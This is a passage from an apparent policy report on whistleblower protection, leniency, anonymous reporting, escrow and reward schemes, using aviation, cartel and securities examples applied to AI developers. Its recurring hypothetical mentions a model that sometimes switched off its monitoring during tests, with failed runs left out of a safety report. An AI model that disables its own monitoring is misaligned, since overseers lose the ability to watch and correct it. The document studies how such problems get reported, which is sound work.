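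The top of each form is an identification strip with the reporter's name and telephone number. Two analysts read the report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and may telephone the reporter to clear up a point. They may not check the story with anyone else, according to Reynard in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy. The analysts delete names of people, companies and any other identifying details from the report. NASA eventually destroys the original report.

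NASA can't correct a hazard itself, so it alerts those who can. In one case Eisenbraun describes, controllers cleared a pilot approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night to descend to 3,500 feet. The pilot asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning it was 4,800 feet. This was the second such report, and the FAA changed its procedures after NASA alerted it to the pattern.

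The returned strip also lets a pilot stay anonymous until leniency is needed. A regulator usually can't forgive someone it can't identify, but here the pilot keeps the strip as a receipt and shows it only if the FAA learns about the flight some other way.

### Two separate protections

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out two promises. The first bars the FAA from using a report, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. This resembles the use and derivative use immunity that a court can order for a witness.

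The second promise matters when the FAA learns of a violation independently, for instance from radar records. It may still record a finding that the pilot broke the rules, but it will impose no fine and no suspension if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It involved no crime or accident, and it did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation, in an earlier enforcement action, during the previous five years.
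- The person proves that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

A report can therefore be inadmissible even though its author remains open to punishment.

| What the pilot did | Can the FAA use the report? | Does the FAA waive the penalty if it learns from another source? |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule by mistake, reported on day 9, clean record | No | Yes |
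| The same, but reported on day 11 | No | No |
| The same, reported on day 9, with a violation found three years earlier | No | No |
| Broke a rule deliberately, without committing a crime | No | No |
| Had an accident or committed a crime | Yes; NASA forwards it with the name attached | No |

The two promises also differ in legal force. The bar on use is a federal regulation, while the waiver appears in an advisory circular, which states that its contents do not have the force of law. Reynard, who directed the system for NASA, thought a scheme like this might start without a waiver of penalties but considered the bar on use essential.

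In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the waiver but keep the anonymity. At that time, one person's report protected everyone involved in the incident. Bond told Congress that the waiver had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the FAA completed 324. He also said at least one airline had handed out blank forms and told its pilots to file one whenever they might have broken a rule. The congressman who chaired the hearings replied that about 28% of the blocked actions had failed because the FAA hadn't asked NASA in time whether a report existed.

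The two sides compromised by keeping the waiver only for people who file a report, can prove they filed it and have a clean record. Eisenbraun expected the new terms to discourage some pilots. They may have, but reports to NASA have since grown from about 5,000 a year to more than 10,000 in a busy month.

Nora should not use a system like this. Her violation was deliberate, so she fails the first condition. It was also probably a crime, so the recipient would forward her account to prosecutors with her name on it. NASA tells people not to report crimes on its form. Hooey (2021), in *Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a presentation she gave as its director, said the system is not for whistleblowing or enforcement. Such a system would suit a tester who had left out the 4 runs by copying the wrong column and might otherwise have kept quiet.

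### What the number of reports can prove

NASA received 11,992 reports in June 2026, including 5,792 from airline and air taxi pilots, 2,022 from flight attendants and 289 from mechanics. NASA says it has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976 and has issued more than 8,150 alerts.

These figures show that people trust the system enough to use it, and not only for the waiver. The pilots' association AOPA reported in 2018 that about 42% of reports had nothing to do with breaking a rule. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that the agency does not verify reports, so a report can show that a hazard deserves checking, as at Las Vegas, but not that the hazard exists.

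The totals can't show whether flying is becoming safer. Between 2019 and 2020 the number of reports fell by 39%, from 107,879 to 65,656, mainly because the pandemic grounded so many flights. Controllers wrote 44.5% of the reports in an early count, but only about 1% by 2009. Flight Safety Foundation reported that their share then jumped to about 10% after NASA began processing copies of reports from a separate FAA programme for controllers. In June 2026 it was under 4%. These swings surely don't reflect changes in how careful controllers were. Fewer than 20% of reports enter the public database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, so counting incidents there would mislead even more.

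Reynard thought it reasonable to say that the system had saved lives, but conceded that nobody can document an accident that didn't happen. The specific corrections are better evidence for his claim than the totals.

### European rules and gross negligence

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) was a response to the concern that accidents could increase as air traffic grows. It requires pilots, controllers, engineers and others to report events that may pose a significant risk, normally within 72 hours, and also allows voluntary reports. Staff usually report to their employer, which informs the national authority. Because whoever receives the report first can often punish the reporter, the regulation relies more on forbidding punishment than on concealing the reporter's identity.

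Its Article 16 forbids employers from treating staff badly because of information in a report. This also protects people mentioned in someone else's report, whereas the American waiver now covers only the person who sends the report. Member states must also generally not bring proceedings over an unpremeditated or inadvertent breach that they know about only from a report, but national criminal law still applies.

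This protection does not cover wilful misconduct. Nor does it cover a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk", combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility, that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. The second exception is in effect a narrow definition of gross negligence, so ordinary carelessness remains protected.

The FAA's current conditions don't mention gross negligence, but American courts have addressed it by interpreting the word "inadvertent". In *Ferguson v. NTSB* (1982), a federal appeals court upheld the suspension of an airline captain who had landed at the wrong airport. The court reasoned that someone who turns suddenly and spills a cup of coffee acts inadvertently, but someone who sets the cup on the edge of a table has made a choice, even if they didn't mean to spill it.

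Under either rule, a careless insider has to guess how their conduct will be classified. Suppose a tester who knew that the model sometimes switched off its monitoring approved the results table without checking whether it included runs where this had happened. A lawyer could call this a lapse or a disregard of an obvious risk, and the tester would find out which classification applied only after reporting.

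### Anonymous tips through a lawyer

NASA can't ask a reporter further questions once it has returned the identification strip, but an insider who reports through a lawyer can answer them and stay anonymous. People seeking an SEC reward can submit tips anonymously through a lawyer. The lawyer checks the client's identity, has the client sign the tip form under penalty of perjury, and keeps the signed original. If the SEC suspects the client of knowingly lying, the lawyer must hand over the form within seven days. The client must reveal their identity to the SEC before receiving any money.

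This works well for Sam, the bystander. If the company has misled its investors about the tests, his lawyer can tell the SEC which logs to ask for and pass its questions on to Sam, who need not be identified for years. The arrangement also discourages invented tips, because a liar risks exposure and a perjury charge.

It does much less for Nora. Her lawyer would hold a signed form that amounts to a confession, and the tip would bring her no leniency. If the SEC discovered her part in the false statement through the logs, it could pursue her without knowing that she was also its source. Her lawyer could then reveal that she had helped, and the SEC might give her some credit, but it hasn't promised to. An anonymous participant would need something like the aviation receipt, which proves that she came forward in time and which the authority must honour.

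### Escrow and the fear of being first

Some insiders would speak if they knew that someone else would too. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, propose giving sensitive information to an intermediary who forwards it only when a stated condition is met. In one of their main examples, a victim of sexual harassment deposits a complaint, and the intermediary sends it to the authorities only after a set number of people have accused the same person. Callisto, an American non-profit, later built a similar matching system for students who had experienced sexual assault.

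Suppose Sam and another tester, Priya, both know about the missing runs, and neither took part in hiding them. Each puts a value of 10 on having the regulator stop the release, which it will do only if it hears from both. A lone reporter loses 20, because the company denies the story and makes life unpleasant for whoever told it. If both report, each loses only 6. Let p be the chance, in Sam's view, that Priya will report. Reporting directly is worthwhile for him if

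p(10 − 6) − 20(1 − p) > 0

so he has to be more than 83% sure of her. Now suppose that an escrow agent holds each report until it has both. If Priya stays silent, nobody sees Sam's report, and he loses only the 1 that we charge him for the risk of a leak. He should deposit it if

4p − 1 > 0

which requires only a 25% chance that she will do the same. They don't have to sound each other out first, which could itself be dangerous.

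Escrow can delay a warning. If only Sam deposits a report, the regulator does not receive it and the company releases the model, though Sam might have warned the regulator had there been no escrow. For urgent dangers, the agent would need a rule for releasing a single report. The agent also has to recognise when two accounts concern the same event, even if one person describes a deleted table row and the other a failure of monitoring. A manager could file a fake report to find out whether a real one exists, so the agent should send a matched pair to the regulator without telling either depositor who the other is.

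A second report isn't enough for Nora. If releasing her account exposed her to an expected sanction of 30, she would lose more than she gained even if Sam and Priya reported too. She needs the release to depend on a promise from the prosecutor. Her agent could tell the prosecutor that it holds an account of a false safety report, written by someone who signed the report but did not order it. The agent would release the account only after the prosecutor agreed in writing not to charge its author if it proved to match that description. This approximates the conditional disclosure that DiGiovanni and Clifton modelled, with a person in place of their commitment devices.

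Both sides then depend on the agent. The prosecutor needs some assurance that the description is accurate, and Nora needs to know that no court can make the agent hand over the account early. Using a lawyer as the agent helps, because legal privilege generally protects what she tells the lawyer in confidence, though it generally doesn't protect existing company records such as the test logs. A deposit would hold her place ahead of another informant only if the prosecutor had agreed to treat the deposit date as the date she reported.

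### Removing a name may not hide the author

A pilot who reports to NASA is one of many thousands who could have written the same account. Suppose that 200 people work on Nora's model and 12 can open the test logs, but only Nora, her manager, Sam and Priya know that the safety report leaves out the failed runs. If the manager learns of an anonymous tip about those runs, he can narrow the suspects to the other three.

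If the intermediary made the tip vaguer, the regulator couldn't act on it. NASA can delete the airline's name from a report about the mountains near Las Vegas because those mountains endanger every airline's aircraft. But a regulator told only that an unnamed AI developer had left some runs out of a safety report would not know where to look. The anonymous channels that some AI laws require developers to provide have the same problem, especially where the manager under suspicion can read the reports.

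Writing style can also reveal who wrote an anonymous tip. In 2012, Narayanan and colleagues tested software on blog posts by 100,000 writers, and it identified the author of an anonymous sample in more than 20% of cases. A company should find it much easier to pick one of three colleagues whose emails it already holds. Having a lawyer rewrite the tip removes much of this risk.

Employers sometimes try to identify anonymous authors. In 2016 Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, had the bank's security staff try to find out who had written a letter criticising a recent hire. They failed, and in 2018 British regulators fined him £642,430.

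Electronic records make an insider easier to identify. In 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, sent a classified document to a news site. The agency's records showed that six people had printed it, and a search of their work computers showed that only she had been in email contact with the site. Nora would face the same sort of check if she opened the logs six months after the tests, when her work no longer required it. Sam, who ran the tests, would have a more ordinary reason to open them. An escrow agent or a lawyer cannot erase the record that an insider left before contacting them.

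### When the case needs a witness

Anonymity may last through an investigation but end when somebody files charges. Sam's tip can lead the regulator to demand the company's logs, which can prove without his testimony that 4 runs are missing. An anonymous tip that leads to no such evidence is worth little in court. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that police could not frisk a young man merely because an anonymous caller had described him and said he was carrying a gun.

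Proving that the omission was deliberate is harder, because the evidence is what Nora's manager said to her. An American criminal defendant has a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against him. Under *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), prosecutors generally can't use a statement a witness gave to investigators in place of her testimony, unless she is unavailable and the defence has already had a chance to cross-examine her. Even the SEC, which by law must protect its informants' identities, may have to disclose them to a defendant once it brings a case.

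An intermediary can keep Nora's name from the prosecutor until the prosecutor has signed a promise. If her manager then goes to trial, she will have to testify in open court, where he and her former employer can hear her.

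## Whether leniency and rewards make insiders report: models and evidence

An insider who fully trusts a promise of leniency may still keep quiet, and a promise that brings in confessions may encourage future offences by lowering the expected penalty. Economists have studied both problems for more than two decades, mostly in cartels. Their models differ on how much leniency to offer, and they are difficult to test because nobody can count the offences that stay secret.

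### How much leniency to offer

In *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution*, Motta and Polo (2003) ask whether an authority should still offer leniency after it has opened an investigation. In their model, the authority divides a fixed budget between reviewing industries and proving cases. Cartel members decide whether to keep colluding, and whether to confess if a review begins. One confession is enough to convict them all, and it frees the investigators to look at another industry. If nobody confesses, the authority has to prove the case itself and may fail.

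The timing of a leniency offer can affect whether a firm reports. As an invented example, suppose that the full fine is 100, that the authority reviews a given industry with probability 0.2, and that it proves half of its cases without help. Before any review, a firm expects to lose 10. Once a review has started, it expects to lose 50, so only then would it accept an offer to cut the fine to 30. In Motta and Polo's model, an offer limited to the period before an investigation attracts no firms.

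Leniency also makes collusion cheaper. In the same example, a cartel that plans to confess whenever a review begins expects to pay only 6 (0.2 × 30) instead of 10. Motta and Polo conclude that the offer is still worthwhile if the authority can't afford to prevent collusion, because it ends more cartels and shortens investigations. But if the authority has so little money that it can hardly ever prove a case, the offer fails because nobody has a reason to confess.

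Spagnolo's survey, *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*, gives more weight to offers made before any investigation. He admits to strong views on the subject. A cartel must be profitable for its members, and each must also prefer keeping the agreement to breaking it. A firm that secretly undercuts its partners normally risks a fine for having colluded. With leniency, it can undercut and report them at the same time and escape the fine. This makes betrayal safer, so the partners have less reason to trust one another and the cartel may never form. Spagnolo argues that penalties too small to make a cartel unprofitable may still break it up in this way.

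He would go further and pay the first member who reports, using the fines collected from the others. Suppose three firms could each earn 120 from a cartel and would each be fined 100 if it were exposed. If the authority pays the first informant 150 out of the 200 it collects from the other two, every member does better by reporting first than by colluding. Each firm can foresee this, so none joins. In theory, the authority then deters every cartel without paying for any investigations. Motta and Polo left rewards out of their model because they thought it politically unfeasible to pay firms that had colluded.

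### A race between two colleagues

Unlike cartels, which last for years, many offences happen only once. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency* (Landeo and Spier, 2018) studies a single harmful act by two people, where the discount depends on the order in which they report. Suppose that Nora and an equally guilty colleague, Tom, both signed the false safety report. The numbers below come from Landeo and Spier's experiment. Each faces a fine of 900. If both stay silent, the regulator catches them with probability 0.4. If only one reports, it catches the other with probability 0.9. If both report at once, a coin toss decides who counts as first, and the second pays the full fine.

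| Expected fine | No leniency | Strong leniency: the first pays 300 | Mild leniency: the first pays 420 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 360 each | 360 each | 360 each |
| Only one reports | 900 for the one who reports, 810 for the other | 300 and 810 | 420 and 810 |
| Both report | 900 each | 600 each | 660 each |

Whatever Tom does, Nora does better to stay silent if there is no leniency and to report if leniency is strong. Under strong leniency, reporting costs her 300 instead of 360 if Tom stays silent, and 600 instead of 810 if he reports. Tom reasons the same way, so both report and each expects to pay 600, although each would have expected to pay only 360 if both had stayed silent.

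Under mild leniency, her choice depends on how far she trusts him. If Tom stays silent, she should too, since 360 is less than 420. If he reports, she should report as well. Let x be the chance, in her view, that he reports. She should report if

420(1 − x) + 660x < 360(1 − x) + 810x

which holds when x is above 2/7, or about 29%. Even if she thinks Tom will probably stay loyal, she may report because she can't be sure enough of him.

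This is also how leniency can deter people. Someone deciding whether to sign compares what they would gain with the fine they expect. Without leniency, signing is worthwhile for any gain above 360. The gain has to exceed 600 under strong leniency, and 660 under mild leniency if both expect the race. So the best discount in the model is the smallest one that still makes both people report, since a larger one only reduces the fines they pay.

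Offering later reporters a discount can also make sense. In one of Landeo and Spier's examples, three people each face a fine of 1, and the chance of catching a silent member is 0.2 if nobody reports, 0.4 if one does and 0.5 if two do. If only the first to report gets a discount and pays 0.2, the others prefer to stay silent, and the average fine is 0.33. If the second pays 0.6 and the third 0.7, all three report and the average rises to 0.5. The group pays more because the extra discounts bring in people whom the first informant's evidence would probably not have convicted.

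The European Commission's decreasing discounts follow a similar pattern. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes the Commission's case against a cartel of truck makers, in which MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while Volvo/Renault, Daimler and Iveco received reductions based on when and how much they cooperated.

The race depends on both people knowing the chance of detection before they act. Landeo and Spier also consider a case in which they learn it only afterwards. People then report only if detection turns out to be likely, and the prospect of having that choice makes the offence more attractive.

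### When leniency makes wrongdoing easier

Baer's *Cooperation's Cost* describes two opposing effects when prosecutors reward defendants for giving evidence. The Detection Effect is the higher chance of catching wrongdoers. The Sanction Effect is the lower penalty wrongdoers expect if they think they will be among those who cooperate.

Suppose that an offence carries a sanction of 100 and that, without cooperators, prosecutors catch 20% of offenders, for an expected sanction of 20. Cooperation raises the rate to 30% and cuts a cooperator's sanction to 20. An offender who thinks he has a 20% chance of getting such a deal now expects a sanction of 25.2, so the policy deters him. An offender who thinks he has a 50% chance expects only 18, so the policy weakens deterrence for him. The second offender may be too optimistic, but he decides whether to commit the crime based on his own estimate.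 Prosecutors can also weaken deterrence by making deals with too many people or making them too generous. In 2008, 13.5% of defendants sentenced in federal courts had cooperated, and in many districts the share was well above 20%.

Raising the basic sanction would restore some deterrence, but Baer warns that it would also widen the gap between cooperators' punishments and everyone else's, giving defendants more reason to lie for a deal. She does not claim that cooperation increases crime overall. Potential offenders generally respond more to the chance of being caught than to the length of a sentence, which favours the Detection Effect, although she suspects that the hope of avoiding prison altogether may be an exception.

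Leniency can also help two wrongdoers make a deal when they don't trust each other. *Leniency Policies and Illegal Transactions* (Buccirossi and Spagnolo, 2005) uses the example of a bribe, but the argument also fits Nora's case. Suppose her manager promises her a bonus for signing the false report, but she has to sign first and no court will make him pay. Suppose also that she has a 10% chance of being caught and fined 100.

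- Without leniency, she can't credibly threaten to report him if he refuses to pay. Reporting would cost her 100, while silence costs her only 10 on average. He would therefore keep the bonus, and since she can foresee this, she doesn't sign.
- With a leniency rule that cuts her fine to 5, reporting him costs her less than silence. She keeps his email about the bonus as evidence, and he pays because he believes the threat. Once he has paid, she would lose the bonus by reporting, so she stays quiet.

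Buccirossi and Spagnolo identify two ways to avoid this. The authority can keep the reduced fine above the fine that a silent offender expects, which is 10 here, but then few people would come forward. Or it can pay an informant more than the most they could expect to gain from the deal, so that nobody can believe a promise to stay silent. Waiving the whole fine, as the American antitrust programme does, isn't enough. In their model, however, the two sides have to create evidence against themselves to use the threat, and investigators could find it. Most of their analysis concerns one-off deals between people with no other reason to trust each other, whereas a manager and an engineer who work together every day may have many such reasons.

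Piccolo and Immordino, in *Organised Crime, Insider Information and Optimal Leniency*, model how much a crime boss must pay a recruit. The recruit learns only during the crime how strong his evidence against the boss will be. If he later gives evidence, the boss will take revenge unless convicted. The stronger the recruit's evidence, the safer he is and the more he gains from an amnesty. Recruits who expect to gain from an amnesty will take part for less money.

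In the example below, a silent recruit faces a sanction of 100, and revenge would mean a further loss of 60 for him. His evidence is equally likely to be weak, with a 20% chance of convicting the boss, or strong, with a 90% chance. The boss faces a sanction of 100 and is safe if nobody talks.

| Cut in the recruit's sanction | Who talks | Pay the recruit needs | Boss's expected sanction | Total cost to the boss |
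|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 10% | Only a recruit with strong evidence | 98 | 45 | 143 |
| 50% | Any recruit | 77 | 55 | 132 |

The smaller amnesty deters the boss more, although it excludes an informant who knows something useful. If the boss faced 300 instead of 100, the larger amnesty would be slightly better, at 242 against 233. Piccolo and Immordino reach the same general result and add that the law can admit more informants if it protects them well against revenge.

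This may not matter much for an engineer who signs a form under pressure, because the effect requires recruits to foresee, when they agree to the crime, that they may later inform and how much they would gain. Piccolo and Immordino also limit their conclusions to people who start cooperating after the authorities have caught them. They cite research on cartels which found that leniency encourages collusion in this way only if firms can wait to seek leniency until investigators have detected them. An authority can therefore avoid much of the harm by offering far more to people who report before an investigation begins than to those who report afterward. That doesn't help with Buccirossi and Spagnolo's problem, because Nora's threat depends on her being able to report before anyone is investigating.

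### Measuring offences that nobody sees

Leniency applications and fines both rose steeply after the Antitrust Division made its offer automatic in 1993. Spagnolo warns against treating this as proof that the policy worked. The authority may have caught more cartels because leniency exposed them, or because there were more to catch. If leniency had deterred every cartel, the number of convictions would have fallen to zero. Researchers have dealt with this problem in several ways.

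The economist Nathan Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, inferred the effects of leniency from the timing of cartel discoveries. Suppose that 100 cartels are active and the authority discovers 10% of them each year. If leniency raises the rate to 16%, discoveries jump from 10 to 16 and then decline as the number of active cartels shrinks. But they won't settle below 10 unless fewer new cartels are forming. Miller examined twenty years of American cartel charges and found that discoveries rose around the time of the new leniency policy and later fell below their old level. Using his model, he estimated that cartel formation fell by 59% and the detection rate rose by 62%. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, since discoveries would also have fallen if the surviving cartels had learned to hide better.

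Experimenters can avoid the problem by creating the offences themselves. Maria Bigoni and colleagues (2012), in *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust*, had people set prices in a laboratory market where they could form illegal cartels. The researchers could observe every cartel, including the ones nobody reported. According to Landeo and Spier, leniency deterred some cartels in the experiment but made the surviving ones more stable. When the researchers paid people to report, prices fell to competitive levels, as Spagnolo's theory predicts.

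Landeo and Spier tested their own model on 288 students in Boston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. The instructions didn't mention crime. Each pair first decided whether to commit "the Act", which brought both of them a known gain but exposed them to the fines in Nora and Tom's table. If both agreed, each had 90 seconds to decide whether to report it. The students played five practice rounds and one that counted, and left with an average of $42.

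| | No leniency | Mild leniency | Strong leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reported, among pairs that committed the act | 0% | 58% | 79% |
| At least one reported | 11% | 96% | 100% |
| Pairs that did not commit the act, for gains up to 660 | 38% | 31% | 31% |

People raced to report, much as the model predicted. Under both kinds of leniency, the most common time before reporting was one second. But leniency did not deter people from committing the act. Among the 26 pairs in each group with gains of up to 660, the model predicted that 4 would hold back without leniency, 15 under strong leniency and all 26 under mild leniency. About 10 actually held back without leniency, and 8 did under each form of it.

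Landeo and Spier suspect that many students assumed they would be the first to report and so planned on a fine of 300 or 420 instead of 600 or 660. Baer worries about the same excessive optimism. Landeo and Spier also mention that some students may not have thought far enough ahead. The groups were small, the full fine was worth only about $31, and no career or friendship was at stake. The experiment is still a warning that a policy can produce many confessions without preventing any offences.

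In 1991 Italy began to offer reduced penalties and protection to mafia members who gave evidence against their associates. Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues (2009), in *Accomplice-Witnesses and Organized Crime*, compiled data on 95 provinces and 26 judicial districts. They report that after the law began, prosecutions for mafia-related crimes rose and the crime rate fell. Since crime fell, the rise in prosecutions was not simply the result of more crime. Many mafia crimes also leave a body or a victim, so the police can count them without a confession, which they can't do with a price-fixing agreement.

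Convictions for belonging to a mafia group also rose, from about 145 a year in 1982–1991 to 326 a year in 1992–1996 and 474 a year in 1997–2001. Other changes could explain part of this rise. Parliament increased the penalties for mafia members when it introduced leniency. In January 1992, the courts upheld the outcome of a trial of hundreds of Sicilian mafiosi. The main witness, Tommaso Buscetta, had begun to talk years before the leniency law existed.

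Acconcia and colleagues report that Mafia members rarely cooperated before they were under investigation, which fits Motta and Polo's model better than Spagnolo's. They also report that few informants came from the Calabrian mafia, which recruits mainly among relatives, so an offer may fail where loyalty is strong enough. In 2001 Parliament began requiring new informants to spend six months disclosing everything they knew before the state decided whether to admit them to the programme. This protected the state against paying for worthless testimony, but it brought back the disclosure problem for informants.

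### Paying informants

Leniency doesn't make up for the salary and friendships an insider may lose by reporting, and it offers a bystander nothing. A reward can compensate for those losses and give a bystander a reason to report. Spagnolo concludes from studies of what happened to informants after they reported that, unless the state rewards and protects them extremely well, "they will come forward only by mistake".

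The best-known American scheme is the SEC's, which awards informants 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, report that it received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. The awards mostly concern tips from earlier years, so the figures don't give a success rate, but an insider can't count on being paid. Insiders who took part in the wrongdoing face extra limits. The SEC doesn't count money that a company owes mainly because of conduct the informant directed, planned or initiated, and the law bars an award to anyone convicted of a crime related to the case. Nora could therefore lose her reward if she were convicted over the same facts, so leniency is valuable to her even if she wants money.

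In July 2025, the Antitrust Division started its own programme with the US Postal Service, for crimes that affect the mail service. An informant can receive up to 30 per cent of a criminal fine of at least $1 million. In January 2026, the Division announced its first award, $1 million to someone whose information led to a case against EBLOCK, a company that runs online auctions of used vehicles. The award was about 30 per cent of the $3.28 million fine EBLOCK had agreed to. A single award can't show whether the programme has increased the number of tips.

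The programme has a ringleader exclusion much like the leniency policy's. A lesser participant may qualify for a reward, but would still need leniency to avoid a charge. Rewards can also interfere with leniency. Ana, the sales manager in the pump cartel, faced about a 27% chance of detection when two rival companies might confess. If a reward gives two bystanders an independent 10% chance each of sending in a tip, her chance of detection rises to about 41%, and she has more reason to report. But if one of them reports before she does, she loses her automatic right to leniency. Rewards for bystanders therefore work best on participants who act quickly, and may leave slower ones with less reason to come forward.

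Spagnolo describes a model by Aubert, Kovacic and Rey in which rewards for individual employees make it more expensive for a company to run a cartel. The company has to make silence worth more than the reward to everyone who knows about the cartel, possibly many people. It may respond by keeping staff it would otherwise replace, or by avoiding innocent contacts with competitors that an employee could report as collusion. They conclude that these costs fall mostly on companies that collude, as long as courts don't make too many mistakes.

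Rewards might also attract false tips. Beri and Baker argue that false tips matter only if they succeed, because companies would then expect to pay fines whether or not they obeyed the law. This seems to understate the problem. Critics of the SEC's scheme, whom they cite, say it has only 30 to 50 people to sort its tips, or at least 500 tips per person each year. A true report can easily wait a long time in such a queue, and Casey and Niblett's worry about weak tips applies even if no false tip succeeds.

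The available evidence suggests that most people who expect a reward still give their employer a chance to correct the problem before going to the government, despite worries that rewards would lead them to bypass it. The SEC reported in 2016 that about 80% of the employees who had received awards had first raised their concerns internally or believed that their superiors already knew. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2010) interviewed people who had sued drug companies under the False Claims Act, which entitled them to a share of the recovery. Of 22 who had worked for the companies, 18 had first tried to fix the matter internally. Both sources cover only people whose cases succeeded, and neither has a comparison group without rewards. The SEC's rules also encourage internal reports. If an employee tells the company first and goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats the report as if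 it had received it on the date of the internal report.

Beri and Baker cite Wallmeier's (2023) review of experiments, which found that rewards make people more likely to report but that the evidence conflicts on whether money weakens their moral motives for reporting.

### Thirty people who reported

Models of leniency usually assume that an insider cares only about penalties and payments. Beri and Baker studied what motivated real whistleblowers. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, and 73% are American. For each case, they spent 90 minutes to three hours reading interviews and press reports and filled in 58 fields. Where the sources lacked an answer, they gave a range, from counting every unknown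 case as a no to counting every one as a yes.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation responsible | At least 90% |
| Took part in the wrongdoing | 20–33% |
| Had a moral motive, alone or with others | At least 87% |
| Bore a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Feared retaliation before reporting | 43–83% |
| Doubted that anyone would act on the report | 40–83% |
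| Feared legal consequences | 17–60% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

The typical person in the sample was a well-educated man in his forties, in a middle or senior job at an organisation with more than 10,000 employees. At least two-thirds reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Half made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last one outside it. This fits the evidence on internal reporting. Few were after a reward, and only four used a legal process that could have paid them.

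Almost all of these whistleblowers, then, came forward at least partly because they thought it was right, and not by mistake, as Spagnolo's remark would suggest. Whistleblowers have a reason to describe their motives as noble, so Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case and by looking at colleagues who had stayed silent. They also cite other research on people who stood to receive large payments, which found that integrity, justice and altruism were the leading motives. Money can still matter, however, because someone with a strong conscience may need a reward to afford the loss of a career.

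Between 6 and 10 of the 30 had taken part in the wrongdoing themselves, so offers limited to bystanders would exclude a sizeable minority. The figures also suggest that fear of the employer was more common than fear of the law, though in 13 cases the sources leave it unclear whether the person had legal fears.

These percentages describe only people whose reports became public and had some effect, so Beri and Baker could not compare them with people whose reports achieved nothing or who never reported. Famous cases probably involve fewer anonymous informants than ordinary ones, which may explain the figure of 13%. They may also involve worse retaliation, since a dramatic punishment makes a better story. With only 30 cases, one person changes each figure by more than three percentage points.

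The sample is least informative about the people leniency is meant for. If fear of prosecution silences most people who took part in an unsafe practice, the only participants in the data are those who spoke up anyway. The low figure for legal fears is therefore weak evidence that leniency is unimportant. To measure the effect of leniency, researchers would need to find people like Nora who knew of a danger, had helped to cause it, and decided to say nothing.

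## Secrecy contracts, trade secrets and dismissal: what binds an AI company in advance

Sam and Nora don't have to negotiate every promise. Legislatures and regulators have already made offers to whole classes of workers, so no official has to hear Sam's story before deciding whether to protect him. This removes much of the disclosure problem for a bystander, though he still has to worry about whether a court would later agree that he met the conditions.

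### Four general rules

The main rules are not specific to AI. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code the most important existing protection for staff of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Most of these companies are headquartered in California.

| Rule | Who may be told | What it protects | What it leaves out |
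|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem | The job of someone who reports a suspected violation of law | The press, lawful dangers, trade secrets |
| US Defend Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | US federal, state or local officials and lawyers, in confidence; a court, under seal | Immunity from civil and criminal liability under trade secret law | The press, foreign officials, dismissal, unlawful access to files |
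| SEC Rule 21F-17 | SEC staff | Direct contact about possible securities violations, despite a confidentiality agreement | Other agencies, the press, most legally privileged material |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, Article 21 | The employer, a competent authority and, under conditions, the public | Immunity for the disclosure, and protection from retaliation | Breaches outside the listed areas of EU law, and the reporter's separate offences |

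Under section 1102.5, Sam could warn his manager first and still be protected. The current text, in the California Legislature's *Protected employee conduct* (2023), also covers employees if the company punishes them because it believes they may report in future. Another clause protects people who refuse to take part in a violation, so Nora could have relied on it before she signed. The state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that a report counts even if the recipient already knew of the violation. Sam would therefore keep his protection if someone else reported first, whereas an applicant for leniency can lose the automatic offer because of someone else's tip.

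The section does not restrict employers from acting against staff who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, and the test logs of an unreleased model may well qualify. LawAI gives two reasons for limiting disclosure. If the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a competitor's secrets by hiring its staff. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help others copy it.

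The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 partly fills the gap. Under the U.S. Code's *Theft of trade secrets* (2018), Sam is immune from trade secret claims if he gives the logs to an official or a lawyer in confidence, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Contractors have the same immunity. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements, and they cannot recover exemplary damages or legal fees from an employee they did not notify.

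Sam might not be liable under trade secret law for handing over the logs, but the company could still dismiss him for it and argue that section 1102.5 doesn't apply. He could lower this risk by describing the 4 missing runs and telling the regulator which logs to demand. The federal immunity also refers only to American officials, so its wording would not cover sending the logs to a regulator in Brussels or London.

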